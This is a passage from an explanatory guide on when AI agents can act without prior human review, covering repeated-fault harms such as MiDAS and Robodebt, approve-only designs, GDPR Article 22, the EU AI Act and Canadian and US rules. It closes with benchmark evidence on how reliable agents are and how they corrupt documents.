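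Canada's rule applies to actions that change a system's state, so it doesn't cover an agent that misses a deadline by leaving an application unread. The harm can still be permanent, because only whoever set the deadline can accept a late application. An organisation should therefore also ask what would happen if the agent did nothing. An ordinary timer, separate from the agent, can pass any unfinished case to a person several days before it is due.

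### When one fault repeats

A small harm can become a large one if the same fault affects many cases. Suppose an agent handles 9,000 invoices a month and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, it makes about 90 a month and rarely more than 120. If instead a single fault has a 1% chance of appearing in any month and spoils every invoice when it does, the average is still 90 errors a month, but most months have none and about one in a hundred has 9,000.

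Real agents can make both kinds of error. Clerks make mistakes too, but thirty clerks are unlikely to start misreading the same clause in the same way on the same morning. An agent applies one model and one set of instructions to every case, so a bad instruction causes the same error in every case it affects. The damage from a repeated fault is roughly the number of cases a day multiplied by the share affected, the harm in each affected case, and the number of days before someone stops it.

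Two government systems repeated errors across tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, though neither was an AI agent.

#### Michigan's fraud findings

The first is MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which the state's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports the results of the agency's later review of 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people received a fraud penalty and didn't appeal.

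| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Share of fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

People also cite a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

Investigators may have caught many of the program's errors, but the comparison can't prove it because the agency may have sent them a different kind of case. Their record was still very poor, since the agency reversed nearly half of the fraud findings they had supposedly investigated.

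Most of the reversals happened because people hadn't intended to commit fraud, although they had received money they weren't entitled to. A fraud finding requires both an overpayment and intent. An agency can check an overpayment fairly easily against wage records, but those records don't show what the person intended, which is almost impossible to check.

Reversing the findings did not undo the harm. Plaintiffs in a class action said the state had wrongly seized their pay and tax refunds without due process, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That was more than eight years after the last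 case in the agency's review.

#### Australia's income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared when claiming benefits. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose their job and correctly declare no income for the second half. Averaging would give them A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

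The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). That is an average of about A$4,070 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Automation greatly increased the number of cases Centrelink pursued. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, says that data matching used to find about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. The department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as staff had investigated. About 20% of contacts ended with no debt, about the same as under the manual process. Glenn objects to calling this an error rate,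 since the department was contacting people to find out whether they owed anything. But at that rate, the number of people who have to explain themselves unnecessarily rises from about 4,000 a year to about 157,000.

The stable percentage was also falsely reassuring. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. But the department had stopped using its powers to get pay records from employers and left people to find their own, sometimes from several years earlier. If they didn't respond or left gaps, the system used the average. Automation had therefore removed both the check and the person who did it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the public inquiry's finding that debts based on incorrect data "were issued with no review".

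A human reviewer who has to follow a bad rule will reach the same bad answer as an automated system, only more slowly. From July 2015, before Robodebt's online system existed, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the inquiry's basic message to be that "There should have been a human in the loop". This is only partly convincing, because that human would have been much more useful with a payslip and the authority to reject the average.

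The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions. It also said departments should publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Publication is especially useful when a fault is repeated across many cases, because one expert who finds it can help everyone affected.

Repairing the harm has taken longer than the scheme itself lasted. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022. Payments to people who choose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

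An AI agent could make this kind of repair harder. With a fixed formula, an organisation can rerun the calculation and list every case the formula got wrong. An agent may treat two similar cases differently, so the organisation needs a log of what the agent read and did in each case.

### Letting the agent approve but not refuse

An organization can protect people from wrongful decisions by letting the agent grant requests or complete cases, but sending every possible refusal to a person. For example, the agent can approve a complete application for a parking permit, but a clerk decides whether to turn someone down. Some laws require a version of this arrangement.

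This asymmetry makes sense when a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant who can't easily contest it, while a wrongful approval costs the organisation a small, known amount. Under this design, MiDAS could have closed cases in which it found no fraud, but could not have accused anyone. The design also keeps most of the savings if most applications deserve approval. If 90% of permit applications are straightforward, clerks see only the other 10%.

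Whoever decides the refusals has to investigate them properly. Someone who sees only cases a machine has already marked as suspicious may come to assume they are all bad, and MiDAS had a 44% reversal rate even when an investigator was involved. A slow queue is also a problem, because an applicant who waits four months for a clerk has in effect been refused.

The main weakness of the design is wrongful approvals. During the pandemic, at least $3.9 billion of the $39 billion paid out by the same Michigan agency was improper, according to a state audit covered in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*. The state was unlikely to recover most of it. The pandemic had overwhelmed the agency, so the audit doesn't show how well automatic approval works in general, but it does show that wrongful approvals can also cost billions.

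Wrongful approvals are also harder to notice than wrongful refusals, because people often complain when they are refused something they deserve, but hardly anyone complains about receiving money they shouldn't have. Dishonest applicants can make the problem worse by changing their answers until the agent approves them. An organisation that uses this design should therefore concentrate its audits on approvals and cap the amount the agent can approve, both per case and in total.

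Some approvals also harm the applicant or other people. Granting access to a folder exposes the people whose records are in it, and a loan can hurt a borrower who can't afford it. The agent should be free to approve a request only when the organisation can bear most of the harm from a mistake.

### Scoring the insurer's payments

The insurer's agent now reads 9,000 invoices a month, or about 450 each working day, and an ordinary program pays them. Suppose someone proposes that the agent also update the supplier file whenever a supplier writes in with a new bank account. That task would score very differently from reading invoices.

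| Criterion | Pay an invoice to the account on file | Change the account on file |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | 0: at most €500 | 2: diverts every later payment, including large ones |
| Reversibility | 1: cancel before release, or recover later | 2: the money has usually gone before anyone notices |
| Checkability | 0: compare with the order and delivery record | 2: a forged letter can look just like a real one |
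| Range of actions | 0: fills in one form | 1: can write to the supplier file |
| Complexity | 0: few steps | 0: few steps |
| Exposure to outside systems | 1: reads suppliers' documents | 2: acts on what an outsider's letter requests |
| Number of cases | 1: 9,000 a month | 0: about 40 a month |

The harm from a changed account number comes from the payments that follow it. The result seems backwards only if the database is considered alone, because staff can restore an old account number in seconds, whereas the insurer can't simply take back a bank transfer. If a supplier normally receives €20,000 a month through the insurer's two invoice processes and chases missing money after 45 days, a fraudster who changes the account number once will have collected about €30,000 by then. That exceeds the €25,000 the insurer counts as a minor loss.

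Payments aren't trivial to reverse either, but the insurer can make it easier. Most invoices aren't due for several weeks, so the payment program can hold each payment for two working days after approval. About 900 payments, worth €162,000, are then in the queue at any time, and staff can delete any of them. After release, the insurer can usually deduct an overpayment from a regular supplier's next invoice.

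The insurer also needs evidence that the impact is low. Suppose its records show that clerks made 300 wrong payments last year and recovered the money from all but 15. At €180 each, those 15 cost €2,700. With losses this small and two days to cancel, it is reasonable to let the payments go through without review, although a strict reader of Canada's rule might still insist on it because released payments take some effort to recover.

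The insurer must also score severity for a repeated fault. Suppose the agent starts to enter the full order total whenever a supplier has delivered and billed only part of an order. If this affects 4% of invoices and overpays each by €60, the insurer loses 450 × 0.04 × €60, or €1,080 a day. The payment program would miss the fault if it checked only that the amount was within the order, so it should also compare the amount with the delivery record. Without that comparison, and with no money recovered, the loss would pass €25,000 on the 24th working day. A monthly audit that caught the fault would keep the loss minor, but a quarterly one could let it reach about €65,000.

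An agent that can approve an invoice or pass it to a clerk, but can't reject it, fits this work well because a small supplier may depend on a €400 payment. If a clerk hasn't settled an invoice five days before it is due, a timer moves it to the top of the queue.

Every request to change a supplier's bank account goes to a clerk, who calls the supplier on the number already on file, never the one in the letter. If each call costs €10, the 40 calls a month cost €400.

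## Where the law requires a person

Some laws require a person to be involved even when the data is low-sensitivity and the task is low-risk, so an organisation can't drop prior review on those grounds alone. It makes sense to check data protection law first, since it covers the most workflows, then the EU's AI Act, then any rules for public bodies, and finally any rule about the particular decision.

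### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts a decision about a person only if it rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's own examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

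The GDPR protects people, not companies, so Article 22 doesn't apply when an agent wrongly refuses a limited company's invoice, even if the company badly needs the money. It can apply to a sole trader's invoice, because the business and the person are legally the same. Article 22 covers ordinary software as well as AI, so moving refusals from an agent to a fixed rule makes no legal difference.

EU data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a prohibition, not as a right that people have to invoke, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. An organisation therefore can't wait for someone to object. The prohibition has three exceptions:

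- the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has given explicit consent

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An organisation can use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

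If a clerk could reasonably make a decision, it is hard to call automating it "necessary" just because that is cheaper. The case is stronger under the authorities' guidelines when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't realistically read them all.

Article 22 doesn't distinguish between favorable and unfavorable decisions. Granting a benefit also has a legal effect, so automated approvals are strictly still covered even if a person reviews every refusal. In practice, most of the legal risk lies in refusals, because people who get what they asked for have little to contest.

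#### Scores that other people rely on

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having its agent recommend a decision and leaving the last step to someone else. The Court of Justice made this much harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank refused a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for the applicant, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that a score is itself an automated decision when the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

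The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

If a landlord's agent scores prospective tenants from 0 to 100 and staff reject everyone below 40 without opening the file, the decision is automated, even though a member of staff sends the rejection. If an outside company supplies the scores, Article 22 can apply to that company as well.

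The court didn't say how often staff would have to follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An organisation can at least measure how often its staff depart from the score. If they followed it in 998 of the last 1,000 cases, they may have been drawing strongly on it, or the score may have been right nearly every time. How they respond to a clearly wrong score is much better evidence of whether they draw strongly on it.

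#### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and its rules on informing people, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

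*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed, so the fine may not stand. It is still a useful warning for companies that think automated decisions affect only consumers. Blocking a driver's account may look like routine administration to the company, but it stops the driver from earning through the platform.

#### Explaining the decision

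People affected by these decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it considers them a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

Explaining a decision could be difficult when the agent is built on a language model. The organisation can ask the model for an explanation, but a plausible one written afterwards isn't necessarily the reason for the decision. It is safer to have the agent establish facts, such as whether an applicant lives in the right district, and let a published rule determine the outcome from those facts. The organisation can then explain the rule and show which facts it used.

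#### A change that is not yet law

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, partly by allowing the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they may not want the Article 22 changes. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure.

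The governments still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament. The existing article applies in December 2026, so it would be unwise to design a workflow around the proposal.

### What counts as human involvement

A decision isn't solely automated if a person is meaningfully involved in it. Under the EU authorities' guidelines, a token review doesn't count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* similarly defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Under this test, organisations must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to assess things like someone's reliability, health or finances.

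The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is updating its guidance to match. On 31 March it published a consultation draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will also inform a statutory code of practice. The final version had not appeared by 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the guidance as forthcoming, so the regulator's position could still change.

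The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the decision is being made and can take it outside the rules on automated decisions. Intervention is a safeguard that comes afterwards, when someone asks for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must really review it and be able to change it.

Decisions made without human review almost always count as solely automated. An audit the following week comes too late to qualify as human involvement, and a manager who set the agent's limits months ago probably took no part in the individual decision either. These controls may make the workflow safe, but an organisation can't use them to argue that a person made the decision. If the agent escalates some cases to a person, those may have meaningful human involvement while the rest of the workflow has none.

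Adding a person to click "approve" doesn't solve the problem. A clerk who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is barely enough time to read the agent's summary and not enough to question it. A review is more likely to count if the clerk can see the original documents, has time to read them, and can disagree with the agent without a manager's permission.

The data protection supervisor for EU institutions accepts in a checklist (EDPS, 2026) that lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight, provided the organisation defines and documents it. This is sensible, but it doesn't create another exception to Article 22. A decision that significantly affects someone is not low-risk just because the agent rarely gets it wrong.

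An organisation also cannot pass its responsibility to the agent or, by implication, treat an agent's unexpected action as nobody's decision. The ICO warned in October that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously, according to *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026).

### The UK's lighter rule

Since 5 February 2026, the UK has allowed most significant automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and has a person intervene if they ask. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

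A British lender may let software refuse a loan without first showing that automation is necessary for a contract, but it still needs people to handle challenges from applicants. If it refuses 5,000 applications a month and 3% of those applicants object, someone must properly review 150 cases a month.

In the UK, the strict approach survives mainly for special category data. An organisation can't make a significant decision solely by automated means if it bases the decision even partly on such data, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is explicit consent. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The sensitivity of the data therefore affects whether the law allows full automation, as well as the potential harm.

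The word "partly" matters a lot for language models. A council might use an agent to handle applications for residents' parking permits. The form might ask only for an address and a registration number, but an applicant could write in the comments box that she needs to park nearby because she has multiple sclerosis, and the agent would then have read health data. If it refused the permit, the council might struggle to show that her illness played no part in the decision, because it can't inspect the model's reasoning as it could inspect a formula.

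The simplest solution is to keep the comments box away from the agent. An ordinary program can send any application with a comment to a clerk and pass only the address and registration number from the rest to the agent. If 6% of applicants leave a comment, the agent can still handle the other 94%.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI in its Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. It treats systems for these uses as high-risk and imposes extra duties on the companies that build and use them. General office work isn't on the list, so most low-sensitivity workflows fall outside these duties.

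The duties aren't yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU delayed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, and to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2028. The omnibus is separate from the unfinished proposal to change the GDPR, and it did not postpone Article 22. An organisation that buys a recruitment agent now should still plan for the delayed duties, since it will probably be using the agent in 2027.

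#### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

The article requires human review before action for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers seem to have chosen not to require such a check for other uses.

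A high-risk agent with good monitoring, a way to reverse its decisions and a reliable stop button might therefore satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act without a person approving each case, but it could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation that checks only the AI Act might wrongly conclude that it can let an agent reject job applicants without human review.

#### The exemption for minor tasks

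Article 6(3) exempts some systems in Annex III areas if they pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
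- prepare for an assessment

The AI Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give examples of narrow procedural tasks, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications. Putting dates and qualifications from CVs into a table could qualify, so a recruiter might not have to treat an agent that does this as high-risk.

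The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The recruiter can have the agent copy "three years as an electrician" into a table, but loses the exemption if the agent also scores how reliable each applicant is likely to be, even if a person makes every hiring decision.

Preparation can also influence an outcome more than it appears to. If an agent summarises each application in five lines and the recruiter reads nothing else, whatever the agent leaves out can't help the applicant, and that influence is hard to call immaterial. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document why it applies. A test of whether recruiters decide differently when they read the full file would be good evidence.

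Article 6(3) is more useful for a single step than for a whole workflow. An agent that takes a benefit application from arrival to refusal does more than prepare the decision. The organisation could instead let an agent sort and index the applications without review and have a person decide them.

### Decisions by public bodies

Public bodies often have additional rules because people can't avoid their powers by going to a competitor. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion. A machine could calculate a fixed fee if a law permitted it, but could not decide whether someone's circumstances justify waiving the fee.

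Canada grades federal decisions by impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses four levels, and departments work out which one applies by filling in a questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Level | Impact | Usual effects | Risk score | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | The system alone |
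| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system alone |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also have specific points for human intervention earlier in the process.

The directive is more permissive about moderate impacts than Canada's guide to agentic AI. A Level II decision made without a person could therefore comply with the directive but fail the guide's test of low impact and easy reversal. A careful department would follow the guide until it had good evidence about its agent.

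Oddly, a department can remove the need for a person to make the final decision by scoring well on mitigation. The tool's 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total, and its 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its risk score drops to about 81, or 48%. That puts it at Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

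Some of the mitigation questions cover measures that reduce harm, such as a way to challenge a decision. Others cover consultation, which is worthwhile but may not reduce the harm from a wrong decision. The tool's instructions are for departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know, which lowers their risk rating. A private company that borrows the questionnaire should choose the highest-scoring answer when it doesn't know.

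The directive covers some things that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it protects businesses as well as individuals, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. Its scope includes an agent that only summarises an applicant's file for that officer and a system that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent.

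The directive mostly doesn't cover clerical work. It applies when a system replaces or assists someone's judgment, so a department can automatically check that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or calculate a cost from published prices, without following it. This is a good test for private companies too, because tasks that need no judgment are usually easier to check.

### Rules for a particular decision

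Even if general laws allow an AI to run without human review, a narrower law may require a person for one kind of decision. The clearest examples are US state laws on medical necessity decisions, in which an insurer judges whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor requested.

A California law in force since 1 January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or other competent licensed health professional to make the final decision on medical necessity. Health insurers can't rely solely on AI to deny, delay or modify care on those grounds, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

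Seven other states followed with laws in 2026, and more than a dozen states have rules in total, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Washington's law took effect on 11 June, Iowa's on 1 July and Alabama's on 1 October. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's on 1 January 2028.

State laws on insurance denials differ in what they let an agent do. Nebraska prohibits an AI algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a denial, which seems to leave room for an agent to draft one and a person to approve it. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, so approving a batch of drafts wouldn't be enough. Texas prohibits an automated system from making an adverse decision, even in part. The American Medical Association summarises all three laws.

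The National Law Review reports that in Washington the reviewer must look at the specific clinical issues in the request. This is a better safeguard than only requiring a qualified person, because a doctor can approve a refusal without examining the request as easily as a clerk can.

These laws broadly let an agent approve requests but not refuse them, so it can still approve a straightforward request for physiotherapy. California and Nebraska also treat delay as a harm, so an insurer can't assume that an agent can safely hold doubtful requests indefinitely, even if it never formally denies them.

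President Trump has issued an order opposing state AI regulation he considers excessive, but KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* describes states across the country as in revolt against it. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so insurers have to follow state AI laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

Lawmakers can also relax a rule for a specific action, as Utah did when it waived part of its prescribing law for an AI system. An organisation needs to look up the rule for the exact decision and place, since knowing the sector isn't enough.

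### The insurer's suppliers

The insurer is based in the EU. Suppose 1,800 of the 9,000 invoices its agent handles each month come from sole traders, such as plumbers and window cleaners, and the rest from companies. The legal position depends on what the insurer does with each invoice.

| Act | Does the law require a person? |
|---|---|
| Pay a company's invoice | No |
| Pay a sole trader's invoice in full | Very unlikely |
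| Refuse a company's invoice | Not under Article 22 |
| Refuse a sole trader's invoice | Possibly, depending on the effect |
| Drop a sole trader because of an automated score | Probably |

Paying a sole trader might have a legal effect because it settles a debt. If so, the insurer could still reasonably rely on the contract exception, since the contract requires it to pay the invoice. It would also need to give the supplier a way to reach a person and challenge the amount, which any competent accounts department already does.

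A refusal is less clear. If the insurer wrongly refuses to pay €400, it still owes the money, so the refusal may not change anyone's legal rights. But the plumber may need that €400 for rent, which could make the effect similarly significant. The insurer can't tell from the invoice whether the plumber needs the money, and having a person decide every refusal is easier than investigating each supplier's finances.

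Dropping a supplier is closer to the Uber case. Suppose the insurer asks its agent to rate repairers on their punctuality and prices, and stops giving work to those with low scores. The effect is probably significant for a sole trader who gets most of their income from the insurer. The insurer's system might also count as high-risk from December 2027, because Annex III covers AI that evaluates people in working relationships or ends their contracts. The insurer couldn't use the exemption for minor tasks, since the scores would be profiling.

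Reading an invoice and filling in a form raises none of these problems. It isn't an Annex III use, and it closely resembles the AI Act's example of a narrow procedural task. The insurer should keep the agent to that job and not have it rate suppliers just because it already has the data.

The clinic invoices need more care if the insurer also sells health cover in California. California's rules cover retrospective reviews as well as requests for future treatment, so they can apply when the insurer refuses a bill for past treatment as medically unnecessary. The insurer already sends clinic invoices to clerks, who can correct the arithmetic but must pass any question of medical necessity to a licensed clinician.

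For ordinary invoices, the existing design avoids most of the legal risk because the agent can't refuse anything. The clerk has to see the original invoice, the order and the delivery record, and must be free to pay an invoice even if the agent has flagged it. If 40 sole traders' invoices a month seem to warrant refusal and each takes ten minutes to investigate, the work takes less than seven hours a month.

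## How often current agents fail, and how the failures look

An agent may make too many mistakes to work alone, even where the law allows it. Published tests show what sort of work agents get wrong and how easy the mistakes are to spot, but an organisation can't learn the error rate for its own workflow from them.

### Capability and reliability

Most headline scores measure whether an agent can do a task at all (capability), not whether it gets the task right every time (reliability). Capability is enough for a programmer who can throw away a bad answer and ask again, but an agent that pays invoices overnight gets one attempt at each, so it also needs to be reliable.

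An agent may be able to complete many tasks that it can't complete reliably. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5 model attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. A manager who saw the agent succeed at a task it completes only some of the time could easily conclude that it had mastered the task.

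The 36% is encouraging in one way, because an organisation only needs an agent that does one job reliably, and some jobs fall in that group. The organisation can find them by running each test case several times.

Newer models are better at computer work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, against 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These averages don't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones each day. If it fails the same ones, people could take those over.

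Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five attempts at each task. They found only small gains in overall reliability, which were moderate on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and barely visible on GAIA, which sets more open-ended research tasks. They suggest that structured work makes consistent behaviour easier. If so, agents may be more consistent at invoice processing, which is even more structured.

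One measure of consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five attempts scores 1, as does one that fails in all five, but an agent that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. Consistent failure is much easier to manage than inconsistent failure, because an organisation can discover it in testing and give those cases to people.

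Rabanser and colleagues also asked agents how confident they were in each result. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. To be useful for deciding what to escalate, confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that reports 98% confidence in every invoice and gets 98% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores won't help anyone find the other 2%. Agents' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

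The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. This was true even of the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although they broke fewer rules overall. This weakness is worrying in an agent that reads amounts of money. The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from only 26 tasks and a language model judged the violations. The newest models tested also have successors now.

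### How errors compound

Most workflows have several steps, and a case comes out right only if every step does. If there are n steps, each is right with probability q, and they fail independently of one another, then:

probability that the whole case is right = qⁿ

If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99.9% of the time, it will get about 1% of invoices wrong (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). The insurer's agent handles 9,000 invoices a month, so it would make mistakes on about 90 of them.

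| Each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.9% wrong | 9.6% wrong | 18.2% wrong | 39.5% wrong |
| 99.9% | 0.5% wrong | 1.0% wrong | 2.0% wrong | 4.9% wrong |
| 99.99% | 0.05% wrong | 0.1% wrong | 0.2% wrong | 0.5% wrong |

When errors are rare, the share of cases that go wrong is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the error rate per step. Cutting a workflow from ten steps to five helps about as much as halving the error rate at every step, and may well be easier.

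#### When independence fails

Steps in a real workflow rarely fail independently. A smudged scan might make the agent misread the supplier, the order number and the amount, which puts three errors on one invoice instead of one error on each of three. The formula therefore overestimates the share of invoices that come out wrong. If the same 0.1% of invoices caused every error, only 0.1% would be wrong.

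The formula is too optimistic if the organisation overestimates q. The organisation may have measured 99.9% by testing each step alone on clean input, but in a long run the agent works from its own earlier output. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes how early errors accumulate, distort later choices and gradually steer an agent away from its goal. Agents also often lose track of what they have already done.

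Dependence between decisions can also make a single failure much bigger. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes an agent reconciling 20,000 lines of invoices against purchase orders, where one slip can shift every later decision onto the wrong record. A slip at line 5,000 would put about 15,000 adjustments in the wrong place. The insurer avoids this by treating each invoice as a separate case and clearing the agent's memory between invoices.

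Some long calculations can't be split up like that. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested a model on MD5, a calculation in which one wrong intermediate value ruins the final result, and compared the task to closing a set of accounts. The model could keep track of the values over a long series of tool calls only when the researchers managed what stayed in its working context and used voting to make the arithmetic reliable.

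#### What checks between steps can do

Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of that step's errors and sends the invoice to a clerk. The undetected error rate per step falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Over ten steps, the share of invoices that go out wrong falls from about 1% to 0.1%, or from 90 a month to 9. Clerks deal with the other 81, plus any correct invoices the check stops by mistake.

Checks work best early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that each decision affects later steps, so an error does the least harm if it is caught before those steps use it.

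A check also shouldn't fail for the same reasons as the agent. If three runs each have an independent 1% chance of misreading an invoice, two or more will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, so a majority vote works very well. But if the same smudge makes all three misread the invoice, the vote confirms the mistake. Comparing the agent's reading with the purchase order is safer because the order doesn't depend on how the agent read the invoice.

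### How agents damage documents

The best evidence on what agents' errors look like comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026). The paper tested how well 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The researchers chose edits that a second instruction can undo, so they didn't have to write a correct answer for each one. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. For each domain, a program compares the content of the original with the result. In a recipe, it penalises changing 200g of butter to 800g, but not to 0.2kg.

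Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. By the end, the three strongest models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The average across all 19 models was 50%.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

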